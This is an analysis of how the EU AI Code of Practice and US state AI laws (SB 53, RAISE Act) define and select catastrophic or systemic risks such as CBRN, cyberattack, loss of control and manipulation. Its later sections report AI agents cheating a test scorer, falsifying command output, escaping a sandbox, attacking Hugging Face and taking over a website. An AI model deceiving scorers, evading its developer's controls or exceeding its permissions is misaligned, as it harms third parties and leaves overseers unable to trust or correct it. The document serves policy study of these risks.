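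If the developer decides to release the model, it must justify the decision in a Model Report to the AI Office and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can examine some of the evidence directly. A serious incident or near miss after release is a reason to update the report.

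CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting tiers in advance prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk when a release decision is close. The Code makes such adjustments harder, because a developer must confirm its framework before putting a model on the market. The developer can still update the framework, and nothing forbids it from moving a tier upwards, but it must record each update and the reasons for it in a changelog and send the update to the AI Office.

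### Keeping a risk off the list

All this work gives developers a reason to keep their open-track lists short, and they can use Appendix 1.2 to do so. It turns the AI Act's definition into three "essential characteristics": a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Six other characteristics, such as speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off further harms, contribute to a risk being systemic, but a risk can lack some of them and still qualify.

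Developers can most easily exclude a risk by arguing that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If many lonely teenagers come to depend on a popular chatbot, its developer should consider the risk to public mental health, which is among the Code's examples. But the developer could argue that this risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because people also grew attached to much simpler chatbots. It would then remove the risk from its list before anyone had tested the model for it.

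Whether this argument works depends on what "specific to" means. The phrase could cover only risks that don't exist below the frontier of capabilities, or it could also cover risks that frontier capabilities make materially worse. A chatbot with a long memory and a convincing manner might worsen the risk in this way.

The experts who led the drafting gave some support to the strict reading. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they urged the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". But their main concern was how many companies the obligations would cover, not which risks the largest developers could leave out. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and feared that the Act's computing threshold would soon capture hundreds of models.

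The Code's examples favour the looser reading. They include discrimination, leaks of personal data and intimate images of real people, which much weaker models can also produce. Under the strict reading, a developer would have to consider these risks and then reject nearly all of them, and it is hard to see why the drafters would have listed them.

A danger that first appears in the most advanced models of one year may be common in cheap models two years later. Under the strict reading, it would then no longer be "specific" to the frontier, even if it were hurting more people than before. This problem doesn't affect the four specified risks, because a developer must assess them without asking again whether they meet the definition.

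Developers could also base arguments on the other two essential characteristics. Concentration of power is one of the Code's examples, but a developer that used a model only internally to gain an advantage over governments or rivals could claim that nothing had spread across the value chain. A developer could also claim that a harm to free expression had only a slight effect on the EU market. This second claim is weaker because, under the Act, an impact on the market can arise from harm to fundamental rights.

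Several provisions limit such arguments. Signatories accept that, where Appendix 1 is unclear, they should interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. They also recognise the precautionary principle, which in the Code means considering how fast AI is spreading and improving when they identify risks. A developer planning to put its chatbot in every school would therefore have a weak case for dropping the chatbot risk on the grounds that few teenagers use the product today.

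### Who can see the open track in use

The Model Report must describe how the developer searched for risks of the five types, so the AI Office can check that a search took place. However, the Code does not expressly require the developer to explain why it rejected each risk.

Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, that providers choose what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. This is slightly overstated for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Rejecting a serious candidate risk, such as mental health, would presumably count as a key decision. But the Office sees these decisions only if it asks, and it needs to know what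 to ask about.

The public sees much less, because the duty to publish summaries is limited. CSET says this limit significantly reduces outside scrutiny. Unless a signatory chooses to publish its list of risks, outsiders have little way of knowing whether it found a fifth risk or how it dealt with one.

Official guidance could narrow the differences between developers. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a detailed legal interpretation of another part of the chapter, with a checklist for companies. It covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. To interpret Measure 2.1 in the same detail, the Commission would have to explain what "specific to" means, and therefore how much a developer can leave out.

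## How were these domains chosen, and what was left out?

The American and European lists are similar because both drew on companies' voluntary frameworks and statements from international summits. Legislators and drafters then shortened the lists. California's final text leaves out most AI help with cyberattacks and has no clause for unlisted catastrophes. The EU's drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the mandatory list, which led to a public dispute with the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act.

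### Company frameworks and summits

Anthropic published one of the first frameworks in September 2023. It focused on catastrophic misuse, mainly CBRN weapons, and on models that act autonomously. OpenAI's first version followed in December and covered cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy. Google DeepMind published its first version in May 2024 with a similar list.

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Its accompanying guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, focused on the organisations with "the highest risks". The summit's declaration named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns, and warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks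 with thresholds for intolerable risks, but the commitments let them choose which risks to cover.

The Bletchley phrase about control reappears in recital 110 of the AI Act. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help readers interpret a law but are not binding on their own.) The recital also mentions the discovery of software vulnerabilities and lower "barriers to entry" for CBRN weapons, and the Code's definitions use much the same language. All four of the Code's specified risks can be traced to the recital. But it also lists harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, so it doesn't explain why the drafters chose some risks over others.

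California's equivalent source is the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom's working group published in June 2025. It found growing evidence that models contribute to CBRN risks and loss of control. Its recommendations were mostly about how to regulate (through transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting) and much less about which harms a statute should list. Legislators had an earlier bill to work from when listing those harms.

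### How the American list changed

That bill was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed that September. It defined four kinds of "critical harm": CBRN weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, and "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

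New York's RAISE Act, introduced in 2025 as *A. 6453*, originally used a definition with only two parts: CBRN weapons and crimes by a model acting with limited human intervention. California's SB 53 then went through a version with four "dangerous capabilities" before the state's legislature settled on the three parts that New York and Illinois later adopted.

| | SB 1047 (August 2024) | RAISE Act as introduced | SB 53 (July 2025 draft) | Final state laws |
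|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release | Expert-level help with creation or release |
| Cyberattack | On critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by a model | Conducting or assisting any cyberattack | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes by a model | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
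| Evading control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Other comparable harms | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Minimum harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million | 100 people or $1 billion | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |

New York's original bill left out SB 1047's separate category for cyberattacks. A model that attacked a power grid on its own would still have qualified, because hacking is a crime, but it is less clear whether a model that gave a human hacker precise instructions would have. The bill counted conduct that would amount to "aiding and abetting", but it also required the model to act with limited human intervention, which is doubtful when a hacker is directing it. The July draft of SB 53 clearly covered such help again, including for attacks outside critical infrastructure, but the final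 text dropped this coverage.

The list of crimes also shrank. SB 1047 included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence, so it could have covered careless mass killings that the final laws probably miss. Arson was also dropped. The July draft covered it as one of California's serious felonies, but the final autonomous crime prong wouldn't clearly cover a model that deliberately burned down $2 billion of empty warehouses.

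Some changes widened the definition. Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act counted evading control as a separate route to catastrophe, although SB 1047 treated the escape of a model's weights as a safety incident if it increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counted evasion as a separate route even when it involved no crime. The bill also halved its casualty threshold between July and September. The original RAISE Act had already counted property damage from CBRN weapons, so a radiological attack that closed a port without hurting anyone could qualify. The final laws kept that change.

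Late amendments to SB 53 restored an exclusion for public information, which the July draft had lacked. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a bill analysis that lists those amendments, describes them as "narrowing and refining" the definitions. The new exclusion is in one respect stricter on developers than SB 1047's. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from any source other than a model covered by the bill, so a small chatbot might have counted as a public source. SB 53 rules this out, but it also drops the reference to an "ordinary person", which makes it easier for a developer to rely on material that only specialists would find.

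### The clause for unlisted harms

SB 1047's clause for comparable harms could have covered unforeseen disasters and some easily foreseeable ones. Suppose a model helps a group design conventional bombs and choose where to place them, and the attack kills 200 people. The weapon isn't chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and people direct every step. None of the categories in the final laws clearly covers this attack, but SB 1047's clause probably would have covered it.

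Such a clause was in the bill from an early stage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of a previous version, lists "other comparably severe threats" among the model's hazardous capabilities. One commenter on *Guide to SB 1047*, a LessWrong forum post, argued that the phrase about grave harms was so broad that courts could easily stretch it to fit a politically convenient case. Another expected judges to keep to the text and offered to bet on it.

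SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company could have broken the law by misjudging what a vague, open-ended clause meant. SB 53 contains no such prohibition, so an open-ended clause would have been much less risky for companies and the case for omitting it was weaker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch", and the legislature narrowed the list of harms as well as the duties.

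### From six risks to four in the EU

The EU list lost entries too, though its drafters explained their changes as they went. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the independent experts completed that November, listed six systemic risks. In December, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to five by folding automated AI research into loss of control, which it called "loss of human oversight". In March, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination, leaving the four in the final Code.

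| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Within loss of control | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on |
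| Privacy | Signatories may add it | Signatories must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Signatories must consider them | For "potential consideration" | Examples to draw on |

The first draft contained the list but asked the public which criteria should define a systemic risk. The second draft included the criteria that the drafters said they had used to compile the list. Some came from the AI Act's definition, and others concerned the nature of a risk, such as how fast it spreads and whether the harm is reversible. Three were practical: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether model developers could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed.

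Discrimination was on the list under those criteria. The second draft gave the example of a model passing illegal discriminatory patterns to many products built on it, but narrowed the entry by excluding intentional misuse and lawful expression. Three months later the drafters deleted the practical criteria, saying that they might change and could depend on a company's circumstances. They refocused the list on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, and it no longer included discrimination. Nothing in the drafts suggests that discrimination had become harder to measure or less widely recognised.

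### The dispute over fundamental rights

In the third draft of the Code, the drafters gave two reasons for leaving some risks out. They cited the focus on high-impact capabilities, and they wrote that other rules were better suited to some serious risks. They pointed to the AI Act's chapters on AI systems and to EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. They added that companies could still choose to assess additional risks.

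*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and other groups, sets out two further arguments for the change in order to answer them. The first was that harms to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model. The second, which the letter quotes from the drafters' explanatory page, was that compliance should be "as easy as possible" and build on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

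The argument from other laws has some force. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants has duties under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and it knows far more than the model's developer about who applies and who gets a loan. But if 500 companies build recruitment tools on one model with a hidden bias against applicants with foreign names, each company can examine only its own tool, while the developer could find and correct the bias once. The second draft's example about downstream products describes this problem. The civil society groups add that the Act gives model developers their own responsibilities, whatever duties it places on others.

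The sharpest legal objection came from people who had negotiated the Act for four political groups in the European Parliament and for the Spanish presidency, which had led the talks for member states. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote that voluntary assessment of rights risks "was never the intention" of the agreement. They argued that the code's drafters had confused the test for which models pose systemic risk with the question of which risks developers must assess. The Act uses a model's capabilities, or its size and reach, to decide whether it poses systemic risk. Once a model qualifies, its developer must assess every systemic risk it poses, including those to fundamental rights. They also cited EU case law under which only the legislature may set a law's essential rules, so a code of practice can't narrow them.

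The letter is persuasive about what the negotiators intended, but it passes over the drafters' best evidence, which is the Act's condition that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. It quotes the later parts of the definition, about reach and fundamental rights, without explaining what this opening condition does. Recital 110 supports the negotiators, because it would be odd for a law to name discrimination as an example and then exclude it by definition. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, makes that point and also argues that the draft made the EU an outlier internationally. But a recital cannot override an article. The Act more clearly supports treating discrimination as a possible systemic risk than requiring every developer to assess it.

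Benifei also told Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, that he thought there was pressure from the United States, and that concessions would never satisfy the Trump administration. The timing is consistent with this, since Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology rules in Paris a month before the third draft, but it is weak evidence of what influenced the independent drafters. The disagreement over priorities also began earlier. In December 2024, before Trump took office, CDT (2024) objected that the drafters gave too much weight to theoretical risks because of their catastrophic scope. It wanted a broader entry for discrimination, without the words "large-scale".

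The objectors got part of what they asked for. The European Commission's final text replaced "potential consideration" with a list of examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they look for risks. It also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a new source of risk, but it did not return discrimination to the mandatory list. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a "compromise" and a first level of protection.

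### Why the lists are short

Severity is the most obvious reason the list is short. The state laws build it into the harm floor, and the EU drafters gave priority to risks that are fast, cascading or hard to reverse. But severity must be weighed against probability. The first draft of the Code listed "low-impact high-probability" as one possible profile of a systemic risk, and later drafts removed it. CDT asked the drafters to explain how they weighed the two, because a ranking by worst case will nearly always put a pandemic above biased hiring, however likely each is.

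Evidence is harder to defend as a reason for choosing these domains. In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. By that standard, rights risks had a strong claim to inclusion in early 2025. The civil society letter quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which counted biased outputs, privacy violations and abusive images among harms that were "already well established". Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to the first draft, warned that the attention to other categories would leave better-evidenced risks short of resources. That criticism is now weaker for loss of control, which had been shown largely in laboratory demonstrations when the drafters chose it but has been supported by real incidents since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

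Selecting risks that can be measured favours those that depend on a model's abilities. A developer can test whether a model finds software flaws without knowing who will use it, but discrimination is harder to test for because it depends partly on the product and the people it affects. Still, developers had published bias scores for their models for years, and the civil society groups pointed to a taxonomy of hazards by the engineering consortium MLCommons as proof that developers could identify such risks in practice.

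The last reason is agreement among developers. A voluntary code needs signatures, and companies will sign more readily if it requires work they already do. The civil society groups feared that the drafters were under "huge pressure" to minimise the Code so that companies would sign. They also objected to using company frameworks as a guide to what matters. They cited nine frameworks from the drafters' explanatory page and found that only one seriously set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias and discrimination. If a regulator copies its list from such documents, it also leaves out any risk that companies omitted for their own convenience, and the risk's absence from the law then seems to confirm that it was unimportant.

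This objection is stronger against the EU Code than against the state laws. The Code's drafters openly appealed to existing frameworks, and their second draft counted developers' established practice as a reason to include a risk. The state laws' autonomous crime category, by contrast, comes from criminal law, and the early company frameworks had no category for murder or extortion. Governments at Bletchley had singled out cyberattacks, biotechnology and control before most companies published their frameworks, so some of the agreement that the drafters found among developers was agreement with governments' own earlier priorities. This agreement is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because companies and governments did not reach it independently.

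## Where do the US and EU texts differ on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control?

CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control appear on both the US and EU lists, but the definitions differ in scope. The table below applies both texts to five scenarios. Each scenario is the worst outcome a developer can foresee from its model, because the definitions concern risks rather than past events.

| Worst foreseeable outcome | Catastrophic risk under the state laws? | Specified risk under the EU Code? | Wording that decides it |
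|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A model helps a novice make a chemical agent that injures 30 people | No | Yes, CBRN | The states require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| (b) A criminal gang directs a model in a ransomware attack that costs $1.2 billion | Probably not | Yes, cyber offence | The states require "no meaningful human oversight" |
| (c) An unsupervised agent carries out the same attack | Yes | Yes, cyber offence and perhaps loss of control | Both texts cover autonomous attacks |
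| (d) A model copies itself out of its developer's systems but harms nobody | No | Yes, loss of control | The states' harm floor applies to the control prong too |
| (e) An unsupervised agent takes $1.2 billion with fake invoices | Yes, if it is a single incident | Not by name | The states list theft by false pretense, while the EU list names no crimes |

These scenarios are all near the edges of the definitions. The US and EU texts all cover many larger disasters, such as a model helping someone release a virus that kills thousands of people.

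### A chemical attack that injures 30 people

A chemical attack that injures 30 people meets the weapons condition in the US state laws if the model gave expert-level help, but it falls below the laws' minimum level of harm. The EU's CBRN definition has no minimum, so a signatory must assess a model that significantly lowers the barriers for novices, however few people would be hurt.

A developer can rarely be confident that a chemical attack would injure no more than 30 people. The same agent might injure 300 in a crowded station, and a model that could help with that may well pose a catastrophic risk under the state laws too. The casualty floor therefore probably excludes few models with serious chemical capabilities.

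New York's amended RAISE Act excludes many more incidents from reporting than the EU Code of Practice does. Under the New York State Senate's text of the Act, harm from a weapon is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, only if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The European Commission's final text of the Code tells signatories to report serious harm to a person's health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within 10 days.

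The US text also sets an absolute standard for a model's help, "expert-level", whereas the EU definition depends on how much easier the model makes the task. A model with no more knowledge than a good chemistry student might lower the barriers for a beginner by correcting their mistakes, without ever giving expert-level help.

Unlike the Code, the state laws exclude publicly accessible information. But the word "significantly" in the Code has a similar effect, since a model that repeats what a search engine already provides hardly lowers the barriers.

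### Ransomware with and without human direction

In the ransomware scenarios, we assume that the $1.2 billion consists of ransoms and destroyed data, because a court might not treat sales lost during the outage as a loss of property.

The states' autonomous crime prong covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it doesn't cover an attack that a gang directs. Ransomware is also extortion, one of the listed crimes, but the same condition applies to those crimes. The control prong probably doesn't apply either, because the model is obeying its user. If an agent attacks on its own, it meets the condition, and with the same losses the risk counts as catastrophic.

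The EU definition covers both attacks, provided they are large and sophisticated. It refers to "enabling" attacks and to malicious actors, so it includes help to human hackers. The Code treats the level of human oversight only as one possible source of risk, so an attack is still covered when a human attacker is involved.

Many real attacks will fall between these two scenarios. A gang might choose the victims, leave its agents to work for three days and check each evening whether any ransom had arrived. Those checks are probably not meaningful supervision, but choosing the victims might be meaningful intervention. The developer's own monitoring is also a problem, because if it counts as oversight, an attack that the developer's staff watched and failed to stop would fall outside the prong.

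The condition does not apply to the weapons prong, even though prosecutors can charge a terrorist who uses a model to make nerve gas. This weakens the best defence of the condition, which is that prosecutors can charge the members of a gang, while nobody may be criminally responsible for what an unsupervised agent does.

Human attackers are also likely to cause much of the damage. In a warning adopted in June, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), an EU body that monitors threats to financial stability, concluded that frontier models lower the barrier to entry for attackers. It expects attackers to rely on models for the more technical and labour-intensive parts of their operations. In August, a speaker from OpenAI predicted that attackers would soon deliberately deploy groups of hacking agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*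 (2026). The state laws would cover such an attack only if the attackers left the agents to act largely on their own.

The oversight condition affects thresholds less than incidents. A model that can carry out a major attack alone can usually also do so for a gang, so a developer that tests for autonomous attacks will detect much of the danger in both cases. It could still miss a model that greatly helps skilled hackers but can't complete an attack without them. Such models may be becoming less common at the frontier, since the Systemic Risk Board also found that frontier models can execute full-scale attacks autonomously.

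The condition matters much more when a gang carries out the attack. The damage then does not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, so the developer has no duty to report it on that ground, even if the damage is $1.2 billion.

### An escape that harms nobody

A model that copies itself out of its developer's systems has evaded its developer's control, but the state laws treat the risk as catastrophic only if it also involves harm above a minimum level. The developer therefore has to consider what the copy could do next. The risk might be catastrophic if the copy could shut down a power grid, but it is not if the developer has good reason to think the copy would sit unused on a rented server.

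The EU definition of loss of control doesn't require any further harm, so a signatory must define capability tiers for this risk even if it can't say what an escaped model would do.

The reporting duties differ in the same way. Under the state laws, a loss of control or the escape of a model's weights is in itself a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An escape that causes neither qualifies only if the model deceived its developer in a manner that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". By contrast, the Code gives "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days.

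Escapes can be harder to classify when the model's weights stay where they are, even in Europe. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) said it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost". OpenAI filed an incident report, but it is unclear which duty this was meant to fulfil. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no reporting deadline obviously applied, because the agents stole nothing and caused no demonstrated harm.

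### An autonomous fraud

Fraud is the only scenario where the state laws go further than the EU text. An AI agent that sends fake invoices and keeps the payments commits theft by false pretense. If the agent had no meaningful oversight and took $1.2 billion in a single incident, the state laws would class the risk as catastrophic.

The EU's four specified risks do not explicitly include theft or fraud. Suppose an agent's owner told it to make money by any means, and it deceived the finance departments of 400 companies. Loss of control does not seem to apply, because the agent did not defy its owner. Harmful manipulation might apply if the agent had deceived a large population, but 400 finance departments are probably too few.

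A signatory would then have to find the risk through its own search. The Code offers some prompts. Its examples of risks include economic security, and its list of dangerous tendencies includes "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to legal duties).

The state laws also exclude some frauds, such as false accounts that cost a listed company's shareholders $3 billion, because lost equity value doesn't count.

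The lists differ in the same way on murder. If someone ordered an agent to kill as many people as possible with a fleet of armed drones and left it to choose the targets, the states' autonomous crime prong would probably cover the attack, provided it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The EU's specified risks probably would not, because the weapons are conventional, nobody has hacked anything and the agent is obeying orders. A signatory would have to identify the danger on its own, as a risk to public security.

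### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed a serious risk but did fairly little harm, so the US and EU texts treat it very differently. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards removed. Agents running on them got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model built for internal use only.

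Two staff members of METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The attack gained them nothing, because most already had the correct answers and OpenAI's scorer did not include the extra check they were trying to defeat.

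The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal analysis from that month, describes the financial harm as limited and notes no physical injury. METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach, so the public account of the damage comes mainly from the companies involved.

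The agents found previously unknown security flaws, divided up the work and kept going for days, although nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", connected its tests to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is good evidence that the public product was safer than the test version, but much weaker evidence about what the models could do without those protections, and the EU's tiers depend mainly on capability.

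The intrusion fits two of the state laws' risk categories but falls short of their harm threshold. It was a cyberattack made up of actions that, in OpenAI's words, "no human directed", and the agents evaded their developer's control. OpenAI could argue that its staff were supervising the tests, but the company was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning during those tests. The known losses were nowhere near the $1 billion threshold.

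All three states still require a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which describes the July intrusion well. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of this risk, according to the law firm O'Melveny. It would now be very hard to defend an assessment that ignored the intrusion.

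The duty to report incidents is narrower. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had already explained why this was likely. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the increased risk would be the hardest element to establish, because the intrusion was far from causing mass casualties or damage.

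California's law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a sealed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion in giving as another reason that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The case for reporting became stronger on 26 August, when METR published its findings. Arnold and Llerena had written in July that the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigators found that they had. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified command output. But the fakes were easy to spot, and the agents usually seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. A court would have to decide whether tricking OpenAI's scoring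 program counts as deceiving OpenAI.

Less than a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously (Fortune, 2026). Astra was a different model, but OpenAI's statement makes it harder to argue that the July agents were far from being able to cause a catastrophe.

The EU Code sets no minimum level of harm, and its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies regardless of the number of casualties. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the AI Office.

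The main doubt is whether the Act applied to the model. The Next Web points out that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model behind most of the activity. The investigators attributed roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Commission would have a firmer basis for acting if that model was on the EU market at the time. The Code's signatories have also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so the Commission may struggle to enforce that promise for a model the Act does not cover.

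### One framework for both texts

A developer can satisfy both texts with one framework if it uses the broader definition in each domain and adds the requirements that only one side has:

| Domain | What the shared framework needs |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tests of how much the model helps both novices and experts, with accidents included and no minimum number of casualties |
| Cyberattack | Separate tests of help to human hackers and of attacks by the model alone |
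| Loss of control | Capability tiers for escaping, self-copying and resisting shutdown, covering internal use and harmless escapes |
| Autonomous crime (states only) | A threshold for murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model, or evidence that the risk is immaterial |

It must also include tiers for harmful manipulation, which only the EU requires, and cover models above the EU's lower computing limit.

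A developer should apply the state laws' harm floor late in its assessment, because if it starts by discarding every scenario with fewer than 51 casualties, it will miss risks that the Code requires it to assess. It can assess each domain without a minimum, then record the tier at which harm above the floor becomes foreseeable. The state laws' duties on catastrophic risk apply from that tier, while the Code requires the developer to decide at every tier whether the risk is acceptable.

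Incident procedures also need to be checked against both the EU and US texts, because the reporting deadlines differ. The Code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. From January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California generally allows 15 days. The EU deadline can apply even when an incident isn't catastrophic, so a team that first checks whether it was catastrophic could miss that deadline.

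Putting US and EU commitments in one published framework creates a legal risk for developers. The states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise made only to satisfy the EU, such as a limit on help to human hackers, might become enforceable in California. The developer could argue that the promise isn't covered, because the state laws define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. A cautious developer may avoid this dispute by putting its EU commitments in a separate document for the AI Office, but then the public may never see its thresholds for help to human hackers.

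## Why is harmful manipulation on the EU list only?

The American definition of catastrophic risk counts only deaths, injuries and property damage, which manipulation rarely causes directly. The EU definition is not limited to those harms, and the Code says that the ability to manipulate large populations or high-stakes decision-makers could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

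Suppose a political consultancy sets up a chatbot that poses as a neighbour and messages two million voters for a month before an election. It remembers what each voter has said, adapts its arguments and never reveals who is paying. A signatory to the EU Code would have to consider this risk because it combines a large population, long personalised conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Under the state laws, the risk isn't catastrophic even if the chatbot changes the result, because the campaign injures nobody, a vote isn't property, and none of the three prongs applies.

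The state laws also wouldn't cover most manipulation of powerful individuals. If a model misled a central bank governor into announcing a disastrous policy and shares fell by $50 billion, the lost equity value wouldn't count.

The clearest exception is theft by false pretense, as with the agent's fake invoices. A model that talked an engineer into disabling its restrictions might also fall within the control prong, but only if the escape could lead to harm above the floor. Incitement is a harder case because the state laws don't list it as a crime, and if a chatbot stirred up a riot in which 60 people died, the rioters would have done the killing.

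SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the July draft of SB 53 didn't list manipulation either, so nothing in these drafts suggests that American legislators considered listing it and decided against it.

### Persuasion or manipulation?

The EU definition of harmful manipulation includes persuasion as well as deception, and every election campaign tries to change the beliefs of a large population. The definition therefore relies on the word "distortion" to distinguish harmful manipulation from ordinary politics, but the Code doesn't define that word.

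Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, makes a similar distinction. It treats an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even if the attempt fails, but interprets the Code as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

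A model that persuaded a million voters with accurate statistics would not be manipulating them under Simon's test. The Code is less clear, because its definition includes "significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion". A cautious signatory would therefore measure how persuasive its model is and separately judge whether people could use that ability to distort beliefs.

### The arguments about a mandatory domain

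The legal argument for including manipulation is based on recital 110 of the AI Act. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* quotes the recital as listing negative effects on democratic processes and "the facilitation of disinformation" among the systemic risks that models could pose.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) warns that persuasive models could favour whichever governments, companies or campaigns have the best access to them. Developers could also tilt a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. The paper also raises the possibility that a model with harmful goals could persuade its auditors. That would make manipulation a route to loss of control, a risk on both the US and EU lists.

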